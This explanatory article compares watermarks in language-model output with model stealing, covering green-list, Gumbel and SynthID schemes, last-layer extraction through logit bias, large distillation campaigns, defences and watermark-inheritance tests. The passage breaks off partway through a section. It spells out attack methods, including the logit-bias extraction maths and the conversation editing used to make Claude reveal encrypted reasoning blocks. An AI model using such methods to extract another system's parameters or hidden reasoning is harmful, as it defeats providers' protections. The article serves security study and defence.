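# Watermarking versus model stealing in foundation models

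## How does a watermark in generated text work?

Watermarking is a defence and model stealing is an attack, and both work on the output of large AI models. A developer who watermarks a model hides a statistical pattern in its output and can later find it with a secret key. Someone who steals a model queries it and uses the answers to recover its parameters or to train a copy that behaves like it. The call for papers of a December workshop at the NeurIPS conference, AdvML-Frontiers' *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), pairs the two, listing "watermarking vs. model stealing" as an example under privacy and security in large multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

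Watermarking can be relevant to model stealing because the thief builds a copy of the model from the same text that carries the watermark. If traces of the watermark passed into the copy, the developer might be able to show where the copy came from. How well this can work depends on the nature of the watermark, which in text is only a pattern in how the model picks its next word.

### From scores to words

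A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step the network reads the text so far and outputs a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(l_k / τ) / Σ_i exp(l_i / τ)

Here l_k is the logit of token k and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. If two candidate tokens have logits 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gap to 88% and 12%, and raising it to 2 narrows it to 62% and 38%. Near zero, the model picks the token with the highest logit essentially every time.

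Once the probabilities are fixed, a random number determines which token appears. The developer can add a watermark either by changing the logits before the draw or by leaving the probabilities alone and replacing the random number with one that only looks random.

### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, took the first route. For each new token, their software does the following:

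1. It feeds the preceding token, or the last few, into a hash function together with the key. The result looks random but is always the same for the same tokens and key.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list, holding a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax and draws the token as usual.

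The next token gets a new pair of lists because the preceding tokens have changed. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%, only one is green, and δ is 2. The watermark raises the green token's probability to e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. A reader wouldn't notice, because either token would fit.

Detection needs the key and the text but not the model. The detector rebuilds the green list at every position and counts how many of the T tokens are green. Call the count G. Someone writing without knowledge of the lists should land on green about γT times, so the test measures how far G lies above that, in standard deviations:

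z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If a passage contains 140, then z = 40 / √50 ≈ 5.66, and the chance of an unmarked text scoring that high is about 8 in a billion. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly use a threshold of z = 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed. A platform that checked a million unmarked texts at that threshold would wrongly flag about 30.

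These probabilities assume that each token has an independent chance of being green, and repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the name forty times will contain forty green tokens that all result from one chance assignment. Counting each repeated sequence only once corrects for this.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, by having it continue news articles for about 200 tokens each. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the test detected 98.4% of roughly 500 marked passages at the threshold of 4. Lowering δ to 1 reduced detection to 76.7%, and raising it to 5 increased detection to 99.6%. None of these settings produced a false alarm on human text, but a sample of 500 is far too small to confirm the false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000, which comes from the theory.

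A large δ makes the text worse, because the green bonus sometimes promotes a word the model would rarely have used. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and exactly one of them is green at each step. With δ = 2, the more likely token appears 98.5% of the time when it is green and 55% of the time when it is red. Averaged over all keys, it appears 77% of the time, rather than the 90% the model assigned.

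Developers also have to choose the context window, the number of preceding tokens that go into the hash. A window of one token produces relatively few lists, which an outsider can work out by tabulating which tokens tend to follow which. A window of five makes this impractical, but changing one token then changes the lists for the next five. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend a window of two or three for the basic scheme. This choice largely determines how easily attackers can remove or forge a watermark.

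### Marks that leave the probabilities alone

The second route is slightly older. Aaronson (2022), in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, described an OpenAI project that would leave the model's probabilities unchanged but replace the random draw with a pseudorandom one, computed from a key that only OpenAI held. When several tokens are equally likely, the software applies a secret function g to each candidate together with the tokens just before it, and picks the candidate with the highest value. The choice looks random without the key, but anyone who has it can add up g over the whole text and see that the total is suspiciously high.

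A method that later papers call Gumbel sampling adds a step to handle unequal probabilities. The key and the context give each candidate token i a pseudorandom number r_i between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i). The exponent lowers the scores of unlikely tokens more, so that over all keys, token i is picked with probability exactly p_i. For example, if token A has probability 0.75 and r = 0.3, and token B has probability 0.25 and r = 0.8, their scores are 0.20 and 0.41, so the software picks B even though it is less likely. The detector recomputes r for each token in the text. These values average 0.5 in ordinary text and more in marked text.

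A watermark is distortion-free if, averaged over keys, each token keeps the probability the model gave it. An OpenAI engineer built a working prototype of one, and a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal. OpenAI never deployed it. According to Aaronson in *Theory and AI Alignment*, one worry was that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google DeepMind built and Google deployed in its Gemini chatbot. SynthID-Text chooses each token by a knockout tournament between tokens sampled from the model's probabilities, and the same token can enter more than once. For each round, the key and the last four tokens assign a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. The token with the higher value wins each pairing, and ties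 are broken at random.

Two rounds are enough to see it work. Say the text so far is "The soup was", and the model gives "hot" 50%, "salty" 30% and "thin" 20%. The key and context happen to produce these values:

| Token | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| hot | 0 | 1 |
| salty | 1 | 0 |
| thin | 1 | 1 |

A two-round tournament needs four candidate words, and here the words drawn are "hot", "salty", "hot" and "thin". In round 1, "salty" beats the first "hot" and "thin" beats the second. In round 2, "thin" beats "salty" by 1 to 0, so the sentence becomes "the soup was thin". The detector later looks up the same values, which for "thin" are 1 in both rounds, and averages such values over the whole text. Unmarked writing averages about 0.5.

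This does not favour "thin soup" in general, because the zeros and ones fall differently under another key. Averaged over keys, each of the two entrants in a pairing wins half the time, so the winner is statistically the same as a single draw from the model, and "thin" still comes up 20% of the time. This does not hold with three entrants per match. If two of the three are the same word, that word should win two times in three, but it wins only 58% of the time because its two copies share one value. Google DeepMind offers these larger matches as a separate setting, which makes the watermark stronger but reduces quality somewhat.

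In the experiments, the tournament usually had 30 rounds. Running all 30 rounds literally would take 2³⁰ entrants, about a billion, for every token, so the paper also gives a version that computes the tournament's effect on the probabilities directly. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, the 30 rounds added 0.57% to the time per token.

Dathathri and colleagues ran a live experiment to find out whether users would notice a watermark. Gemini's servers sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, and the researchers compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. These ratings are a crude measure, but a smaller controlled study, in which raters compared marked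 and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side, also found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

So the claim about quality looks solid for single answers. But in the configuration that Google DeepMind tested, the "distortion-free" guarantee covers only one response at a time, and answers to the same prompt become somewhat less varied. The paper's main detection results also allow a false-positive rate of 1%. That may be low enough for sorting web pages, but anyone planning to accuse a competitor would want a much lower rate, and would therefore need more text.

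### Where the signal runs thin

All of these schemes embed the watermark by influencing which of several plausible tokens the model generates, so they cannot mark text where only one token is plausible.

The tournament shows this most directly. If the two entrants in a first-round match are different words, the chance that the winner has value 1 is 75%, the same as the chance of getting at least one head in two coin tosses. If both are the same word, the chance stays at 50%, as in unmarked text. After "2 + 2 =", almost every entrant is "4", so that position gives the detector almost no evidence.

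For the green list, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved a bound on the same effect. They measure how spread out the model's probabilities are with a quantity they call spike entropy:

S = Σ_k p_k / (1 + c·p_k)

The constant c depends on γ and δ, and is about 0.76 for γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. With those settings, the expected number of green tokens is at least 0.88 × T × S, where S is now the average over the text. The news passages had an average S of 0.807, so the lower bound is 142 green tokens out of 200. The actual mean was 159.5. If the model were certain of every token, S would fall to 0.57 and the bound to 100, the number expected by chance.

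The passages that escaped detection fit the theory. In one, the model repeated a quotation from a sports report almost word for word, and z was −1.13. In another, dates and time zones determined most of the tokens, and z was only 2.40. The test caught every passage outside the quarter with the lowest entropy.

Length also matters because, for a fixed share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of T. A passage that is 70% green has z = 5.66 at 200 tokens, but only 2.0 at 25.

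Watermarking may get harder as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next tokens, and that training on human feedback can narrow the options further. Code and exact factual answers already leave little room for a watermark, and they are among the outputs that someone copying a model's abilities would most want.

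### Marks in use in late 2026

Text watermarking was mostly optional until Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts, explains how to comply. By the end of July, the European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

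According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the Code calls for a watermark only on free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks. By 2 February 2027 they must make their detectors interoperable, so that a fact-checker doesn't have to try each company's tool in turn.

Images and other files can carry more than one kind of mark, and the Code generally expects at least two layers. One is a watermark in the content itself. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) explains that software adds an image watermark after the model has produced the picture, whereas a text watermark is added during generation. Android Authority (2026) reports that both Google and OpenAI use SynthID watermarks for images. The other layer is signed metadata, a cryptographically protected note attached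 to the file that records how it was made. The usual standard is C2PA, which camera makers also use. The note is good proof of origin while it is attached, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. Plain text copied from a chat window has no file to carry such a note, so the Code accepts a watermark alone.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August, identifies Claude's watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, an existing design. Anthropic applies it worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to Europe. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not published the exact settings.

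By early December, nearly the whole Claude range carried the mark, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. For most models, this included output served through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the mark when a user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k sampling settings. This exception matters to anyone collecting output in bulk.

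Anthropic says the mark is weak in short passages, factual text and most code. When Claude only corrects someone's grammar, it may change too few words for the mark to be detected, but a translation carries the mark in full because Claude chose every word. A positive result means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A negative result does not show that a person wrote the text, because heavy editing or paraphrasing can remove the mark and other companies' models use different keys.

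Few people can run the test. In early December 2026, the detection service was still in private preview, open to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to selected businesses that must check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

Marking under Article 50 is meant to make the artificial origin of content detectable, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and the Commission presents the Code as a measure against deception and misinformation. None of this was developed to catch model thieves. Claude's mark carries no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. If Anthropic found the mark throughout a rival's training data, it would have good evidence that Claude had produced or processed that text, but it could not tell from the mark who had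 sent the queries or whether they had permission to train on the answers.

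## What can an attacker take from a model through its API?

Companies that sell access to a large model usually keep its parameters, the numbers produced by training, on their own servers. Customers send prompts through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and get text back. An attacker with the same access can try to recover the parameters or, without learning them, reproduce the model's abilities in a separate model.

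Tramèr and colleagues started this line of research in 2016 with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copying simple models, such as logistic regressions and decision trees, from commercial prediction services. Their methods and later ones did not scale to large language models (LLMs), and until 2024 nobody had shown that an ordinary customer could recover any parameters of a commercial LLM.

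### Recovering the last layer

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) recovered one layer from each of two OpenAI models. The attack is now mostly obsolete because OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive.

The layer in question is the last one, which produces the logits. Its input is the hidden state, a list of h numbers that summarizes the text so far. The layer multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get one logit per token. The vocabulary is much larger than h. The first LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

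This means that the logits cannot vary freely. Take a toy model with h = 2 and four tokens, in which the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three queries might give:

| Query | Hidden state (secret) | Logits of the four tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

An attacker who sees only the logits can still notice that the third list is exactly twice the second minus the first. Any further query would also return some combination of the first two lists. Four logits could vary in four independent directions, but these vary in only two, so h must be 2. The number of independent lists is the rank of the matrix they form. Against a real model, the attacker sends random prompts until new answers stop raising the rank, which then equals h.

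Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction, and looked for where these drop to nearly zero. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with h = 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The estimate was within one of the true size for five of the six open models they tried. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

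The same logits also reveal W, but only up to a linear transformation. Suppose someone doubles the first column of W in the toy model and halves the first number in every hidden state. Query 1 now multiplies rows (2, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (4, −1) by (0.5, 2), and the logits are still 1, 2, 3 and 0. More generally, for any invertible h × h matrix G,

W·g = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·g)

where g is the hidden state. The attacker can find W·G for some G but cannot tell from the logits which G it is.

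No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned full logits. OpenAI's did return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities after softmax, for the five most likely tokens. It also had a "logit bias" option, with which customers could raise or lower the logits of up to 300 tokens of their choice. Adding a large bias B to an unlikely token i pushes it into the top five, where its log-probability y_i appears beside that of the usual favourite, y_R. Softmax subtracts the same amount from both, so that amount cancels, and the gap between the original logits is

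z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

If B is 20 and the two log-probabilities are −0.01 and −5.01, the token's logit was originally 15 below the top token's. One query can measure four tokens this way, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 queries for each prompt. An attacker who only wants to find h needs the logits of slightly more than h tokens.

Recovering the whole last layer cost about $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage, and revealed hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the team found only the hidden size, which cost about $200 for one version, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI, which had permitted the attack, confirmed the sizes but asked the team not to publish the one for gpt-3.5-turbo. Finlayson and colleagues, who discovered the same weakness independently, estimated that size at about 4,096.

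The attack recovered only the last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers, because those are not linear, and they expected no immediate practical consequences from the theft of the last layer. But the hidden size is a clue to the size of the whole model, which companies often keep secret.

Closing the hole completely would have meant removing logit bias, which honest developers use, for example, to force output into a fixed format. A milder fix, forbidding customers from combining logit bias with log-probabilities, makes the attack about ten times more expensive. The attack still works because an attacker can adjust the bias on a token until it just becomes the model's top choice, then work out the token's logit from the bias required.

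An output watermark is no help against this kind of theft, because a stolen matrix contains no generated text.

### Copying the abilities

Distillation is an easier route for someone who mainly wants a model's capabilities. A developer collects a teacher model's answers to many prompts and trains a student model to give similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's owner forbids it, as Anthropic does in its terms of service. The attacker is after the text that the API was built to deliver, so distillation doesn't require a technical flaw like the one in the logit-bias option.

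Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and a lab can use such grades as the reward signal when training its own model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

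Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger. Anthropic now attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five of them:

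| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

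These counts cover several kinds of activity. Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and trained its Qwen models on the result. Zhipu used Claude largely to clean up reasoning it had already harvested. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept answers for training. Of the other two laboratories, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company.

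The US government made similar accusations the same month. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models among the companies' targets. The agencies believe the companies have taken billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

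In February, OpenAI had also complained to a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes an operation, first seen in July, to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic has published counts, dates and descriptions of methods, but not the traffic logs behind them. It says it traced the campaigns in its February account through IP addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That would be strong evidence if others could examine it.

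The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, well after R1's release early that year. The agencies may have been thinking of later updates to DeepSeek's models, but the list does not separate versions.

Several American companies have reported similar activity, so large-scale collection probably took place. It is much less clear how far the resulting models depend on it. NSA, CISA and FBI conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of AI development at the companies behind them. But a log of queries usually doesn't show what went into a training run or how much it helped. Anthropic could sometimes see more, because SenseTime used Claude to write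 its distillation software and monitor its training.

Chinese critics see a political motive behind the American response. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes it as a new round of technology controls carried out "in the name of distillation", and attributes it to unease about China's progress, especially with open-source models. This is an academic interpretation and does not rebut particular charges.

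The word "theft" is also legally doubtful. LawAI considers a trade-secret claim over distillation very unlikely to succeed under current US law, and points out that if every breach of a company's terms of service counted as theft, the word would cover almost anything. Companies have a more serious legal argument when someone uses false identities or other tricks to get around access limits.

### Prevention and its costs

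Developers have no simple way to block distillation, because an attacker's request may look just like a customer's. They have put much of their effort into protecting the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because that reasoning is especially valuable for training.

Anthropic measured how much a model's full reasoning helps someone copying it. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A student trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Summarising therefore makes the copy worse, but a model that scores 71.8% is still useful. Without the student's score before training, it is hard to say how much of the benefit the summaries withheld.

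Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks. A developer's software sends each block back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Attackers found that they could get Claude to print a block's contents by editing the conversation before it. To prevent this, the API now returns an error if anything before the block has changed, according to *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's help page for developers. The rule first applied to new accounts and covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2.

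Honest developers edit conversations too. They shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders, or change which tools the model can use halfway through a task. Many of them now have to rewrite their software. They can instead have the API drop the affected reasoning, but Claude then continues without it and may use many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar approach. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports the main result, which is that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei nevertheless thinks that hiding the reasoning is a mistake. Users pay for those tokens, and someone running an AI agent may need to read them to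 notice that it has stopped following instructions before it does damage. Research such as Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* also found that protected reasoning could still leak.

Companies also screen accounts and requests. Anthropic can demand proof of identity from suspicious customers, and it uses classifiers, automated programs that sort requests, to look for attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of their first attack. Anthropic also tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

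Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that its new methods had reduced the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, specifies that this means the number of reasoning tokens extracted. Anthropic calls the evidence early. It can presumably count only the extraction it detects, so both the before and after figures would omit a distiller who passed for an ordinary customer.

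The classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, according to 许. If that rate applies to each request, a business that sends a million legitimate requests could have up to 1,000 of them blocked and would still be charged for them. Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic amounted to trillions of tokens.

Some attackers switch to other models. Anthropic watched Zhipu give up on copying the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model and move to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because Zhipu's staff judged their safeguards weaker. Screening accounts cannot directly stop a laboratory that buys transcripts from a reseller, as SenseTime did.

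A more aggressive defence is to let the distiller have the answers but make them bad training material. Antidistillation sampling does this while the model is choosing its words. The developer takes a small model as a stand-in for the student and makes a second copy, with parameters shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse at, say, mathematics. At each step, every token k in the large model's vocabulary gets a new logit:

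l′_k = l_k + λ·(log q_worse(k) − log q(k))

Here q and q_worse are the probabilities that the stand-in and its worsened copy give the token, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. If the stand-in gives a token 20%, the worsened copy gives it 22%, and λ is 10, the token's logit rises by about 0.95. Training on many tokens chosen this way should push a student towards the worsened copy.

Like the bonus in a green-list watermark, this method makes the large model less likely to choose the words it otherwise would, and a large λ causes it to make more mistakes. The method also depends on the real student learning in roughly the same way as the stand-in. Trace rewriting lets the large model reason as usual, then has a model rewrite the reasoning before delivery so that it still supports the right answer but teaches a student less. This adds computation to each response, and customers who read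 the reasoning to check on the model no longer see how it actually reached its answer.

In an advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. Limiting the changes to suspects leaves most customers unaffected, but a developer suspected by mistake may get slightly worse answers and never find out. If the company blocked the request instead, the developer would see an error and could complain. Distillers are more likely to notice the altered responses, since the advisory also reports that they run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures.

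## Can a watermark show that one model was trained on another's outputs?

A neural network can itself be watermarked, separately from its outputs. In 2017, Uchida and colleagues hid a signal in a network's parameters, which an owner can read back after obtaining a suspected copy. A year later, Adi and colleagues trained a network to give prearranged answers to a secret set of trigger inputs, so that the owner can identify a copy just by querying it. These marks help when someone leaks or steals a model's parameter file, because the copy includes the mark.

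Watermarks in a model's parameters don't help against distillation, because a student gets its parameters from its own training run. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the teacher's owner doesn't train the student and so has no chance to mark it. But the student does train on the teacher's text, so a watermark in that text can serve as evidence if some of the watermark carries over to the student.

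### How a student inherits a watermark

A watermark is radioactive if training on marked text leaves a measurable trace in the student model. The term comes from image research. In 2020, Sablayrolles and colleagues subtly altered pictures in a dataset and could then recognise models trained on it, even when they had altered only 1% of the pictures.

In text, the trace is a bias in word choice. Suppose the key favours "thin" after "the soup was". A student trained on many watermarked answers will see "thin" there more often than the teacher's own probabilities would produce, and will learn to write it more often. This happens even with a distortion-free watermark, which preserves the teacher's probabilities only on average over all keys. A developer who keeps one key favours the same tokens in the same context every time.

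*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes two tests for whether a suspect model was trained on a watermarked model's outputs. In the open-weight test, the developer runs the suspect model on a text, records its most likely next token at each position, and uses the watermark key to check whether these predictions contain an excess of the tokens the watermark favours. In the black-box test, the developer has only text generated by the suspect model and checks that text for the same excess. A student model learns the watermark's bias only for contexts it has seen often, so the black-box test skips any position whose preceding tokens don't also occur in a sample of the teacher's watermarked text. Both tests give a p-value, the chance that a model not trained on the watermarked outputs would score at least as high.

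A student model picks up its teacher's watermark much more weakly as the watermark's context window grows. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained Llama-7B on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from a watermarked teacher, then tested for the watermark in samples of a million tokens. When one preceding token determined the favoured tokens, both the green-list watermark and SynthID-Text gave p-values below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. With two, the green-list watermark still gave 2 × 10⁻²³, but SynthID-Text gave 0.58, which is no evidence of a watermark. With three, neither was detectable. A longer window allows many more possible contexts, so each one appears less often in the training data. Contexts that made up less than about 1 in 20,000 of that data left almost no trace in the student.

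The published SynthID-Text design uses a window of four preceding tokens. Anthropic has not disclosed the window for Claude's version, so it is hard to say how detectable the watermark would be in a model trained on Claude's text.

In May, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) got much stronger results in *TextSeal*, using the open-weight test and a window of three tokens. TextSeal is Meta's variant of Gumbel sampling. With the original method, a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so TextSeal switches randomly between two keys, using the second for about 10% of tokens.

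For the distillation test, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote solutions to 5,000 maths problems once with each of three watermarks (TextSeal, Gumbel sampling and SynthID-Text) and once with none. The researchers threw out wrong, unfinished and repetitive solutions, which left about 2,000 to 2,400 per version. They also dropped problems that the student model, Qwen2.5-3B, could already solve. They then trained this small open model from Alibaba on each set. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, and training on watermarked solutions worked about as well as training on unwatermarked ones.

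All three watermarks carried over to the student models. For TextSeal, the p-value was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴, or 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ when the test gave more weight to positions where several tokens were plausible. With equal amounts of training text, plain Gumbel sampling left the strongest signal.

But Sander and colleagues had the student's parameters and ran the test on the same solutions it had been trained on. A developer investigating a rival would usually have neither. The student may also have partly memorised those solutions, including the tokens the watermark favoured. That would still prove that the student was trained on them, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the watermark would appear in new text the student generates.

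### A test that needs only the suspect's text

*Watermark Basins*, which Meta researchers published in October 2026, describes a much better black-box test. Chang and colleagues trained the same base model once on watermarked solutions and once on unmarked ones, then compared the parameters. Most of the change was the same in both models and came from learning maths. The rest was in a direction specific to the watermark key. Moving the parameters of the model trained on watermarked solutions slightly along that direction destroyed the signal, while much larger moves in the maths direction left it detectable.

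Someone with only API access can't see the parameters. WM-Basin, the new test, looks for the same direction in the suspect's text:

1. **Turn text into gradients.** The developer collects the suspect's answers to 1,900 prompts and runs them through a probe, a small model that has never seen the watermark. For each answer, the software computes a gradient, a long list of numbers describing how the probe's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. It averages these lists. It then does the same for text that the teacher writes under the real key and under each of 999 decoy keys, which nobody has used to mark text for customers.
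2. **Remove what clean models share.** All these averages look alike, because they all come from maths solutions. The developer therefore collects answers from 43 public models that never trained on the marked text, finds the 100 main directions in which their gradients vary, and subtracts those directions from every average.
3. **Rank the real key.** The software measures how closely the suspect's remaining gradient points in the same direction as each key's, and checks where the real key ranks among the 1,000.

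A toy example shows why the second step matters. Suppose a gradient had two numbers, the first reflecting maths and the second the watermark. The suspect's gradient is (10, 1), the real key's is (10, 1.2) and a decoy's is (10, −1). Similarity is scored from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The suspect scores 0.9998 with the real key and 0.98 with the decoy, and these scores are hard to tell apart in noisy data. Removing the first number changes them to 1 and −1.

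The p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys scoring at least as high as the real key) / 1,000

so a real key in first place gives 0.001. This works because the same random process generates the real key and the decoys, and the software treats them identically. If the suspect never learned from text marked with the real key, that key has no advantage and is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places. It's like a police line-up of 1,000 people with a witness who never saw the culprit: the witness has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the suspect. The argument needs no assumptions about how gradients behave.

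The expected false-positive rate is an average over keys, but a developer uses only one. Chang and colleagues tested all 1,000 keys on clean models at a threshold that should flag 5% of the models. The test flagged 4.3% with the median key, but between 23% and 26% with the worst key, depending on the context window. Some of that spread is chance, since even if every key had a true rate of 5%, the worst could reach about 13.5% in a sample this small. A developer would want to test its own key on many clean models before accusing anyone.

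The main experiment covered 24 student models, from 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters, with 50 training runs each. That makes 1,200 students for each context window. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the two black-box tests detected:

| Preceding tokens | WM-Basin | 2024 test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

Most of these experiments used TextSeal to watermark the teacher's outputs. In a smaller experiment with SynthID-Text and 50 students per window size, WM-Basin detected 100%, 98% and 78% of the students at the three sizes tested, while the older test never detected more than 8%. This is encouraging for SynthID-Text users, although the experiment didn't test windows longer than three preceding tokens.

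Chang and colleagues argue that the students WM-Basin misses are mostly those that failed to learn maths, so a copier can escape detection only by giving up the ability it wanted. This fits the smallest models, which learned almost nothing and mostly went undetected, but not Qwen3-8B. With a three-token window, students built on its chat version scored 90% on GSM8K, and WM-Basin detected 92% of them. Students built on its base version scored 87%, but WM-Basin detected only 24% of them.

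### What weakens or removes the trace

In the main experiment, all the training solutions came from the marked teacher. Chang and colleagues then mixed in unmarked solutions, using a three-token window and a 1% false-positive rate. WM-Basin did no better than chance when 10% or less of the data was marked, and its detection rate passed 90% once the marked share reached 75%. A laboratory that uses Claude as one source among many could easily keep the marked share below 75%.

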